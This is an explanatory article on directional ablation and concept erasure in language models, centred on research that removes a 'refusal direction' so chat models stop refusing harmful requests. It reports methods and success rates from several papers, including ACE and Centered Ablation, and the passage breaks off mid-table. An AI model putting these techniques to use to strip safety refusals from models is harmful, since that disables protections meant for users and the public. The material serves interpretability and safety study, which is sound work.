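# How directional ablation and concept erasure select the inputs they change

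## What does it mean to remove a direction from a language model?

Directional ablation edits a language model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes with, while the model runs. A researcher chooses one direction in the space of these states and subtracts from every state the part that lies along it. If removing the direction stops a behaviour, the researcher has evidence that the model relied on that direction to produce it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, in which removing a direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests. Concept erasure, a related and older line of work, tries to remove a specified kind of information, such as gender, from a model's representations so that later decisions cannot depend on it.

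### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The models that Arditi and colleagues tested have between 18 and 80 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written x. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of an activation as 1,536 numbers in a small Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in a larger one.

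A layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. In outline, leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer does this:

x after the layer = x + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token after the last layer.

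Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. This is why researchers often measure that activation to study how a model has represented a request.

### Concepts as directions

A direction is a vector r of length one in the same space as the model's activations. The projection of an activation vector x on r measures how far x extends along that direction. It equals the dot product r·x, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that the projection on a concept's direction rises with the strength of that concept in the text. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that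 found such directions for truth, sentiment, humour and the topic of a text, among others. This is still a hypothesis, and a given concept may have several directions or none.

The usual way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects two contrast sets, one of examples with the concept and one of examples without it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the same layer and position. Then

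δ = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing δ by its length, which is the distance between the two means, gives the unit vector r. Whatever varies in the same way in both sets averages out, but any systematic difference between them stays in δ, whether or not the researcher intended it. If more of the harmful examples than the harmless ones happened to be commands rather than questions, δ would partly reflect that difference.

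### Ablation, addition and erasure

Directional ablation replaces each activation x by

x′ = x − (r·x)r

The number r·x is the amount of r in the activation x, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, x = (5, 10), and the direction were r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the edit subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8), leaving (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection on r is zero. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to r, which in a real activation covers all but one of thousands of dimensions.

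Activation addition is simpler:

x′ = x + cδ

Here c is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. Every activation receives the same vector, whatever the input. The vector pushes activations towards the examples with the concept if c is positive and away from them if c is negative.

Concept erasure is defined by its goal rather than a formula. It transforms activations so that no predictor from a stated class can recover the concept from them. The class matters because more powerful predictors may still recover a concept that simple ones cannot. Most of the work discussed here uses linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a cut-off. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess.

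*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for concepts that are represented along many directions. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats until new classifiers can no longer predict the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which aims for linear guardedness while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper also applied LEACE at every layer of large language models to measure how much they depend on part-of-speech information.

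Researchers judge concept erasure by whether a classifier can still find the concept in the activations, but they usually judge directional ablation by how the model behaves afterward.

### The refusal experiments

Before studying directions, Arditi and colleagues looked for a circuit, a set of individual components that together produce refusal. In a forum post previewing their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they reported finding only the circuit's rough outlines and gaining little insight. So they studied refusal at a higher level, asking whether many different harmful prompts all lead to one common feature in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal.

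The researchers computed each mean from only 128 instructions. The harmful ones came from public safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Taking the difference in means at different places in a model gives many candidate vectors. For each model, they kept the candidate whose ablation best suppressed refusal on separate validation prompts, considering only those that caused refusal when added and hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when ablated.

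They then ablated that single direction at every layer and every token, because later layers can write the component back into the residual stream if it is removed at only one layer. They also proved that permanently changing the model's weights so that no part of the model writes along r has the same effect as editing the activations while the model runs.

The experiment covered 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the trained numbers that define a model). The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and ablation reduced refusal in all 13. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the share of answers that a separate safety classifier judged harmless fell from 97% to 15%. These final figures differ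 because a model can stop refusing without producing anything harmful. In the opposite test, adding the difference in means made the models refuse harmless instructions.

The main result is strongest when measured by refusal phrases and varies more across models when measured by actual compliance. On HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests, a classifier decides whether the model did what the request asked. With each model's default system prompt in place, the edit's success rate ranged from 4.4% for the largest Llama 2 model to 84.3% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

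Removing the direction seemed to change little else. Arditi and colleagues measured an average drop of less than one percent on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, in most cases indistinguishable from noise. The two exceptions were the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which lost 6.3 points on the mathematics test GSM8K, and the 34-billion-parameter Yi, which had smaller but measurable losses on other benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse, so the lower scores may also come from the loss of refusal.

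Some of this mildness comes from the selection procedure. The researchers had already discarded every candidate direction whose ablation disturbed harmless prompts too much, so the one they chose was bound to have fairly small effects on similar prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many of the models they examined, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means directions had side effects too large to pass this filter. Ablation is therefore mild for only some of the directions that separate two sets of prompts. The benchmark results are still evidence of mildness, since the filter did not use mathematics questions or science quizzes.

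### More than one refusal direction

The experiments in the 2024 paper show that one direction is enough to switch refusal off in these models. They don't establish whether other directions would also work, though the phrase "a single direction" in the title could suggest that none would. Later work found several that do.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation, adjusting a vector until ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful prompts and had little effect on harmless ones. They found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. Every direction they sampled from these cones influenced refusal to some degree, though less reliably as the dimension grew. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense than being at right angles, because ablating one barely changed how strongly the others appeared in the activations at any layer.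 Ablating several of these together suppressed refusal more than ablating one.

Refusal may also be separable from the recognition of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated two directions in three models, one at the end of the user's instruction and the other at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Pushing activations along the first direction tended to make a model answer that a harmless request could cause harm, while pushing them along the second tended to make it refuse without changing its answer about harm.

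Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a request lacks necessary information or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 refusal categories in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the model for which they give the comparison, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. When they ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates in the non-safety categories were still roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

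The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on a vector. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name.

### A formula without an "if"

The formula x − (r·x)r applies the same r to every token of every prompt, with no threshold and no classifier to decide first whether a prompt is harmful. Yet its reported effects vary greatly between prompts. Edited models answer harmful prompts that they refused before the edit. In a sample of harmless instructions given to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Arditi and colleagues could not tell the edited model's answers from the original's, and the two were often identical.

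A comparison in the same paper suggests that harmless prompts are not robust to every edit along this direction. The researchers also tried subtracting the difference in means itself, a fixed vector, from every activation at a single layer, and this suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did. They then measured cross-entropy loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts each next token, on answers that the unedited models had written to harmless instructions. Averaged over the 13 models, their figures give a rise of about 0.02 under ablation and about 0.31 under subtraction, and the rise was larger under subtraction in every model. The difference is less consistent on the Alpaca collection's own answers, where four of the Llama models had a slightly lower loss under subtraction than under ablation.

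The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since ablation acted at every layer and subtraction at only one. But this makes the result more puzzling, because ablation disturbed the models' own text less despite intervening in more places. Both edits are applied regardless of the kind of prompt, yet ablation mostly leaves the model's responses to harmless prompts unchanged.

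## How can an edit with no gate affect some inputs and not others?

Directional ablation subtracts (r·x)r from each activation x, so an activation with a large projection on r changes a lot, and one at right angles to r doesn't change. The edit therefore affects some inputs more than others without first checking the prompt.

### One form for several edits

Any edit that moves activations along a single line fits the form

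x′ = x − s(x)w

The write vector w gives the line along which the edit moves the activation. The selection score s(x) is a number, calculated from the activation, that sets how far it moves and which way along the line. When w has length one, the activation moves by exactly |s(x)|. An explicit gate is a separate rule that decides whether to apply an edit, and in this form it is a score that jumps between zero and a fixed value:

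| Edit | Selection score s(x) | Write vector w |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | r·x | r |
| Subtracting the difference in means δ | the length of δ, for every x | r |
| Subtracting δ behind an explicit gate | the length of δ if r·x is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | r |

The selection score is often linear, meaning s(x) = a·x − b for some vector a and number b. The vector a is called the selection vector because activations that extend far along it get a high score, and b sets the value of a·x at which the score is zero. In ablation, a = r and b = 0, so r determines both how much each activation changes and the line along which it changes. Some methods instead choose one vector for the amount and another for the line.

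Subtracting δ involves no selection, since a is zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of steering as a pure translation, which shifts every activation by the same vector. If two groups of activations follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions that differ only in their means, a translation turns one group into the other with the least movement, measured by squared distance. If their spreads also differ, the best shift depends on x. The paper proposes blending several shifts between clusters of activations, with weights that depend on the input. The direction of movement then varies between inputs, so a form with a single w cannot describe it.

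A translation also preserves every difference between activations. If a harmful prompt's projection was 7 units above a harmless prompt's before the subtraction, it is still 7 units above afterwards, and later layers could in principle use that gap. Ablation sets both projections to zero, which removes the gap.

### Four activations

Suppose activations have only three coordinates and r is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table compares ablation with subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from every activation.

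| | Activation x | r·x | After ablation | After subtracting 7r | Projection after subtracting 7r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5, 1) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 0 |
| B | (1, 0.5, 3) | 1 | (0.4, −0.3, 3) | (−3.2, −5.1, 3) | −6 |
| C | (4, −3, 2) | 0 | (4, −3, 2) | (−0.2, −8.6, 2) | −7 |
| D | (−2, −1, 0) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−6.2, −6.6, 0) | −9 |

The two edits change A identically. Ablation removes only 1r from B and leaves C unchanged, while subtraction moves B and C by 7 units each. C is not a small activation, but its projection is zero because the contributions from its first two coordinates, 2.4 and −2.4, cancel.

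If A stands for a harmful prompt and C for a harmless one, the table illustrates how Arditi and colleagues explain the difference between the two edits. They plotted activations of the 7-billion-parameter Gemma on harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the difference in means moved the harmful activations towards the harmless ones, but it also pushed the harmless activations far outside their normal range. They note that ablation also moves the harmful activations towards the harmless ones, but without shifting the harmless ones too far.

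Ablation can act at every layer and still change little if the activations' projections onto the ablated direction are small at each one. This would explain why ablation disturbed the models' own harmless answers less than subtraction did. The explanation assumes that harmless activations project close to zero, which the formula does not guarantee, and it relies on a picture of one model's activations. A stronger test would check whether the harmless prompts with the largest projections are also the ones whose answers change most.

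### Selection by degree

Ablation has no cut-off, so it treats projections of 2.9 and 3.1 almost alike. An explicit gate with its threshold at 3 would change only the activation with the larger projection, and it would subtract 7r from A and nothing from B. Ablation avoids such all-or-nothing mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that benign inputs stay unchanged. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, call this property self-gating. They state that ablation at the last layer leaves an activation unchanged only if its cosine with the direction is exactly zero. Few real activations will meet that condition, so most benign inputs change a little.

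Making the edit stronger or weaker doesn't alter the selection. With a strength α, the formula becomes

x′ = x − α(r·x)r

If α is 0.5, A keeps half of its projection of 7. If α is 1.5, the edit leaves A with a projection of −3.5. In both cases A still moves seven times as far as B. Dang and Ngo point out that raising α because the edit barely affects some harmful prompts will increase the change to benign prompts by the same factor.

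### Negative projections

Ablation changes D, in the table's last row, even though D already points away from r. It adds 2r to bring D's projection up to zero. If r represents refusal, ablation pushes such an activation towards refusal. An edit that left negative projections unchanged would need a different score, such as the larger of r·x and 0.

Dang and Ngo measured the cosine between activations and the refusal direction at the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a chat model with about 3 billion parameters. The average was 0.32 for harmful prompts and −0.28 for benign ones. Ablation therefore changed typical activations of the two groups by similar amounts relative to their length, in opposite directions.

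They use the cosine, which is the projection divided by the activation's length, because the model rescales each activation to a standard size before converting it into scores for the next token. Earlier layers rescale their inputs in a similar way. Losing 2 units therefore affects a short activation more than a long one. In the example, the edit changes A by 98% of its length and B by 31%. It changes D by 89%, so D is affected nearly as strongly as A, although its projection is much smaller.

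### Selection token by token

Each token has its own selection score at each layer, and the prompt as a whole has none. Arditi and colleagues estimated each refusal direction at a single token position near the end of the prompt (the fifth from last in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) but ablated it at every position, including those in the answer.

A harmless prompt could therefore contain a token that ablation changes strongly. For example, "kill" might have a large projection on the refusal direction in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Attention could then carry the effect to later tokens whose own projections are zero. A harmful prompt, meanwhile, may consist mostly of tokens that ablation barely changes.

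The score also depends on how the model represents a request, so a harmful request can score low. Arditi and colleagues tested the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model with an adversarial suffix, a string of odd text they had optimised to stop a model refusing. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the cosine with the refusal direction was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with the random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Ablation would therefore have had little to subtract at that token, even though the requests were as harmful as before. The experiment covered only one suffix and one model, which is too little to tell how common this is.

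### Why a small change can flip an answer

How far an activation moves doesn't determine how much the model's answer changes, partly because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs r·x − 0.5 when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. Ablation changes its output from 6.5 to 0 on A and from 0.5 to 0 on B. On D the output is 0 both before and after the edit, even though D moves twice as far as B. A neuron that responded to negative projections in the same way would change its output on D but not on A or B.

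The choice of the next token adds another threshold. Dang and Ngo isolated this step by ablating only after the last layer, where just the rescaling and one linear map remain between the activation and the token scores. They proved that the edit then has the same effect on the ranking of tokens as this formula:

new scores = old scores − α√d · cos(r, x) · f

Here d is the number of coordinates in the activation, and f, called the footprint, is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The footprint depends on the direction r and the model's weights but not on the prompt. It determines which tokens gain and which lose, while the cosine, which does depend on the prompt, determines by how much. Across eight models, the formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited answer on 96.1% of prompts.

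Whether the top token changes also depends on how far its score was above the next token's. If the two leading tokens score 10.0 and 9.9, a relative shift of 0.2 can reverse their order, while a shift of 4 cannot reverse a lead of 5. After this last-layer ablation, Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, despite the average cosine of 0.32. A selection score predicts how far an activation will move, but predicting whether the answer will change requires more information about the model.

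### The same selection in the weights

Ablation can also be a permanent change to the model's weights, which Arditi and colleagues call weight orthogonalization. An attention or MLP block ends with a matrix W that takes an internal vector t and adds Wt to the residual stream. Orthogonalization replaces W by (I − rrᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The matrix rrᵀ turns any vector x into (r·x)r. Multiplying out gives

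(I − rrᵀ)W = W − r(rᵀW) = W − r(Wᵀr)ᵀ

For the input t, the block now adds

Wt − ((Wᵀr)·t)r

This applies the general form to the output of one block. The write vector is r, and the selection vector is Wᵀr, which is in the same space as the block's internal vectors. For an internal vector t, the score (Wᵀr)·t equals r·(Wt), the amount the block would have written along r without the edit.

In an MLP, each coordinate of t is the output of one neuron, and the matching entry of Wᵀr measures how strongly that neuron writes along r. A neuron whose output is near zero on a token contributes almost nothing to the edit there. The model's own neurons can therefore sharply limit which inputs the edit changes, even though the edit adds no gate.

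Arditi and colleagues calculated the same number, r·(Wt), to find which parts of the small Qwen model produce the refusal direction. They identified the eight attention heads (units within an attention block) that wrote most strongly along r on harmful instructions. When the adversarial suffix was added, these heads wrote much less along r, and their attention shifted from the instruction to the suffix. Orthogonalizing the heads would therefore remove much more from their output on the plain instructions than on instructions with the suffix.

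Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived the selection vector Wᵀr differently in *Steer2Edit*. They considered weight changes of the form λukᵀ, where u is the direction in which the output changes, k determines which inputs trigger the change, and λ sets its strength. They found that k = Wᵀv makes the change correlate most strongly, across inputs, with the component's existing contribution to a chosen direction v. When v = r, this k is the selection vector of orthogonalization.

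The theorem holds because the existing contribution is already (Wᵀv)·t, so choosing k = Wᵀv makes the two quantities proportional and their correlation perfect. It justifies this k only if the edit is meant to act where the component already writes along v. Sun and colleagues do depart from orthogonalization in the strength λ, which they set separately for each attention head and neuron according to its average contribution. Components with weak average contributions get no edit. They criticize activation steering for applying the same change to all tokens, which is true of activation addition but not of ablation.

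Two parts of the weight edit, the output biases and the embedding matrix, are less selective than the rest. A block adds the same output bias whatever its input, so removing r from the bias changes every token equally. Subtracting the difference in means also changes every token equally, because it is equivalent to changing the bias of the preceding MLP. The embedding matrix supplies the initial vector for each token. Orthogonalizing it removes an amount that depends on the token but not on its context, so the word "kill" loses the same amount in every prompt.

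The size of the weight change also depends on how strongly W writes along r. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, give this size as |α| times the length of Wᵀr, so a matrix that never writes along r doesn't change. They tested whether size alone explains an edit's effect. From the weights that produce token scores, they built a direction for a set of target words, such as capital cities and chemical elements, and removed half of it from the output matrices of the small model Pythia-410M. The log-probability of the correct target words fell by 3.8 to 4.1 on average, making them roughly 40 to 60 times less likely. Random directions, scaled to give weight changes of the same size, lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.03. The choice of direction therefore matters, but changing the direction changes both r and Wᵀr, so the comparison can't separate the effect of which inputs the edit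 selects from the effect of the direction it writes.

### Removing r from what a component reads

The same projection can go on the other side of a matrix, where it removes r from the input that a component receives. For a matrix W that reads the activation x,

W(I − rrᵀ)x = Wx − (r·x)Wr

When the edit removes r from a component's input matrix W, the selection vector is r and the write vector is Wr. The component then responds as though its input x had no part along r, but that part stays in the residual stream for other components to use. Orthogonalizing an output matrix instead lets the component respond to r in its input but stops it from adding anything along r to the stream.

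If every component, including the final map to token scores, ignored r in its input, the outputs would match those under full ablation except for the effect of rescaling, which uses the length of the whole activation. The choice of side matters more when researchers edit only some components.

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased knowledge of topics such as Harry Potter from two chat models by editing both the MLP matrices that read from the residual stream and those that write to it. Editing only the reading matrices tended to erase more than editing only the writing matrices, but it leaves the stored content in the weights, so they edited both. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which side is edited, because each side's edit used a different direction. For each group of neurons linked to a topic, the reading edit used the direction that most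 activates the group, and the writing edit used the direction the group writes.

Ruscio and Thompson tested two edits that used the same direction, at a single layer about two thirds of the way through several models. The read edit changed the matrices that compute attention scores, and the write edit changed the output matrices of attention and the MLP. At the edited layer, only the read edit could affect attention scores, because the output matrices are applied after the scores are computed. In later layers, the read edit disturbed attention scores 0.93 to 0.97 times as much as the write edit. The two edits had the same nominal strength but changed the weights by different amounts, so the ratio doesn't compare edits of equal size.

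### What later ablations remove

Arditi and colleagues ablated twice per layer, once after attention and once after the MLP, which makes 64 ablations per token in a 32-layer model. The first ablation removes the token's original projection onto r, leaving a projection of zero. The next block adds Wt, so the new projection is r·(Wt), and the next ablation subtracts only that amount. Each later ablation therefore changes a token only by as much as the preceding block wrote along r.

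Orthogonalizing the weights has the same effect as repeated ablation because, if an activation has no component along r when it reaches a block, removing r from the sum after the block is the same as stopping the block from writing along r. This holds only if every earlier contribution is also free of r, so it fails if a researcher orthogonalizes only some of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

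With repeated ablation, every score after the first depends on the edited model's own computations, so it can differ from the projection recorded in the unedited model. Suppose three blocks in the unedited model write 2, 3 and 2 units along r, so that the projection grows from 2 to 5 to 7. Ablation removes 2 units after the first block. If the second block would have written its 3 units regardless, ablation removes those too. But if it wrote most of them in response to the 2 units already present, it may now write only 1, and ablation removes 1.

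Contributions along r can also cancel, so a projection of zero near the end of the model doesn't mean that ablation has no effect. Suppose one block writes 3 units along r and a block four layers later writes −3, leaving the unedited projection at zero from then on. Repeated ablation removes the 3 units as soon as they appear, so the layers in between run without them.

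## From what zero point is the projection measured?

The projection r·x measures how far an activation extends along r from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. Ablation therefore leaves a harmless prompt's activations almost unchanged only if they lie near zero along r. In many models, however, activations of all kinds cluster around a shared mean that is far from the origin. If r points partly along that mean, activations from ordinary text also have a sizeable projection on r, and ablation changes them.

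### Activations far from the origin

In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) described an activation as the sum of an offset common to all text, some amount of the behaviour of interest, and a remainder. They wanted vectors for activation addition, such as one that would turn a story into science fiction. When they took the mean activation over stories of one genre, the common offset dominated the vector, and the tokens that best matched it were words like "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" for both science fiction and sports. After they subtracted the mean over general text, the best matches included "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

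Later measurements indicate its size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the average activations of different tokens lie about 0.6 to 0.7 times as far from their common centre as that centre lies from the origin. At GPT-2's last layer, the ratio is 0.3. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports an average cosine between random activations of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model, at the layers where languages share the most. If activations were scattered evenly around the origin, that average would be close to zero.

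The difference in means doesn't contain the offset shared by both groups, because the subtraction cancels it. But the activations that the edit later changes still include the offset, which shifts their projections onto r by an amount that depends on the angle between the offset and r. If the two are at right angles, the offset adds nothing to any projection, however large it is.

### A worked example

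Suppose activations have two coordinates, the benign mean is m = (10, 0), and r = (0.3, 0.954). The benign mean has a score of

0.3 × 10 + 0.954 × 0 = 3

so ordinary inputs score around 3. A target activation displaced from the benign mean by 4r is at about (11.2, 3.8) and scores 7. The two differ by 4 units, but ablation removes 3 units from the benign activation and 7 from the target. Both end up at (9.1, −2.9), which isn't where ordinary activations were before the edit.

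If r tilted slightly against the shared mean, at (−0.3, 0.954), the benign mean would score −3 and a target displaced from it by 4r would score 1. Ablation would then move the benign mean three times as far as the target, even though their scores still differ by 4.

### Affine concept editing

One repair is to measure the projection from somewhere else. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that researchers have no good reason to treat the origin as the place where a behaviour is absent. Typical activations are far from it, and the typical level of most behaviours in a network isn't "none". An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their method, affine concept editing (ACE), uses the constant to move the zero point to the benign mean m:

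x′ = x − (r·x − r·m)r + cδ

The number c sets how much of the behaviour to put back. At c = 0, the edited activations have the same projection on r as the average harmless prompt, and at c = 1 they have the same projection as the average harmful one. Removing a behaviour means setting c to 0, which gives the selection score r·x − r·m. The selection vector and write vector are both r, as in ablation, but b is r·m instead of zero.

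In the example, r·m is 3, so the benign mean scores 0 and the target scores 7 − 3 = 4. The edit leaves the benign mean unchanged and moves the target exactly onto it.

For every input, the activations produced by ablation and by this form of ACE differ by the same vector, (r·m)r. Each edit gives all activations the same projection on r, which is 0 for ablation and 3 for ACE in the example, so later layers receive no differences along r. The zero point therefore determines which inputs the edit changes and where they all end up along r, but it doesn't affect how much information about the concept remains.

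Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten models, editing every token at one layer near the middle of the network, which they chose by looking at the results. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, c determined whether the model refused, almost regardless of the prompt. Activation addition didn't achieve this. Control was most complete at c = −0.5 and c = 1.5 rather than at 0 and 1, so matching the average projection of harmless prompts wasn't quite enough.

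The clearest case for moving the zero point was Hermes Eagle, a model built on RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token instead of looking back with attention. Plain ablation made the model produce nonsense, while ACE left it coherent. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation changed its activations much more than was desirable, unlike in Llama 2.

Ablation works better on other models without the correction. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared plain ablation with ACE using automatically selected directions. In one test, Gemma-2-9B complied with 46% of harmful prompts under plain ablation and 78% under ACE, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 complied with 89% under plain ablation and 57% under ACE. The paper suggests that models may represent refusal in structurally different ways. The comparison can't settle this because the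 two edits differed in scope as well as zero point, with plain ablation acting throughout the network and ACE at only one layer.

### Centered Ablation

Dang and Ngo proposed a different repair, Centered Ablation, which keeps the origin as the zero point and changes the direction. They scale the benign activations to equal length, average them, and take the unit vector m̂ along the result. They then remove from r the part that lies along m̂ and rescale what is left to length one:

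r_c = (r − (r·m̂)m̂) / ‖r − (r·m̂)m̂‖

x′ = x − (r_c·x)r_c

In the example m̂ is (1, 0), so r_c is (0, 1). The benign mean scores 0 and the target scores 3.8. The target's score is below the 4 that ACE gives because Centered Ablation leaves out the part of the difference that lies along the shared mean. It keeps a fraction √(1 − ω²) of the separation between the group means, where ω = |r·m̂| is the overlap between the direction and the shared mean. Here ω is 0.3, so the fraction is 0.954.

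The repairs also treat benign activations differently when these vary along the shared mean. The last row of the table adds a benign activation at (14, 0), which lies in the same direction as the benign mean but farther from the origin.

| Activation | Score under ablation | Score under ACE | Score under Centered Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mean (10, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Target (11.2, 3.8) | 7 | 4 | 3.8 |
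| Distant benign (14, 0) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

ACE subtracts 3 from every score, which is right for the average benign activation but not for this one. Centered Ablation gives a score of zero to anything on the line through the origin and the benign mean. But it leaves the target at (11.2, 0), 1.2 units from the benign mean, so a classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

Centered Ablation depends on using the benign mean. When Dang and Ngo instead projected out the mean of harmful and benign prompts together, the edit lost nearly all its effect in simulations on a Qwen and a Llama model, changing the top token in at most 7% of cases. LEACE also uses an overall mean, but subtracts it from the activation instead of projecting it out of the direction. Projecting out the top principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, which need not be the direction of their mean,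 would be worse still. In the three models they checked, the difference in means had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.99 with that component, so most of the refusal direction would be removed with it.

### How the shared mean reaches the token scores

At the last layer, the formula that Dang and Ngo proved for the token scores shows exactly how the zero point affects the output. It follows from writing the old scores as

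old scores = √d · Mx / ‖x‖

where d is the number of coordinates and M is the fixed matrix that converts the rescaled activation into token scores. Since r·x equals ‖x‖ cos(r, x), replacing x by x′ = x − α(r·x)r gives

new scores = (‖x‖ / ‖x′‖) · [old scores − α√d · cos(r, x) · Mr]

Mr is the footprint f, so the edit changes the token scores by a fixed vector multiplied by a cosine. The factor in front multiplies all the scores equally, so it can't change which token comes first. It does matter if the model samples its next token at random, because full ablation shortens the activation, which spreads the scores further apart and favours the leading tokens.

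Dang and Ngo then split the cosine into two parts:

cos(r, x) = (r·m̂) · cos(m̂, x) + (the part that doesn't involve m̂)

The last part averages to zero over the benign prompts used to calculate m̂. The average benign cosine is therefore r·m̂ times the average of cos(m̂, x). The paper calls this value a floor, and changing α won't remove it.

They reported these average cosines for the difference-in-means direction:

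| Model | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | −0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.44 |

In the Qwen model, the origin happens to be a good zero point. Gemma-2-9B resembles the worked example, with ordinary text scoring well above zero, and the Llama models resemble the version with the sign reversed. The sign helps explain why plain ablation changes harmful prompts too little in some models and changes everything too much in others. The overlap ω can't distinguish the two cases because it is an absolute value.

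Centered Ablation raised the average cosine in Llama-3.2-3B from 0.32 to 0.58 for harmful prompts and from −0.28 to 0.00 for benign prompts. Dang and Ngo attribute the original direction's weak effect to the part of r that lies along the shared mean, which does not help separate the groups. With an overlap of 0.44, this explains a drop only from 0.58 to about 0.52. The remaining drop to 0.32 comes from the shared mean itself, which has a negative projection on r and cancels part of the harmful prompts' score.

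### Tests on eight models

Dang and Ngo compared plain ablation, Centered Ablation and ACE's offset with c = 0, all at the last layer. They used eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they drew six calibration samples of 256 harmful and 256 benign prompts and estimated the directions separately from each. They then tested the edited models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 benign instructions held out from calibration.

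Centered Ablation raised the success rate on harmful requests from 10.3% to 56.7% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 33.6% to 62.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of answers that opened with a refusal fell from 86% to 19%. The success rate in the other six models changed by at most 2.6 points.

The low starting points reflect ablation at one unusual place, since Dang and Ngo changed only the activation after the last layer, when most of the model's computation was complete. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer, which nearly eliminated refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Dang and Ngo make no claim about edits in the middle of a network, where later layers would process the change and their formula wouldn't apply, so their results can't show that plain ablation at every layer has the same weaknesses.

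An answer to a benign prompt counted as rewritten if its text similarity to the unedited model's answer was below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of answers rewritten under each edit.

| Model | Overlap ω | Plain ablation | ACE's offset | Centered Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.022 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.034 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
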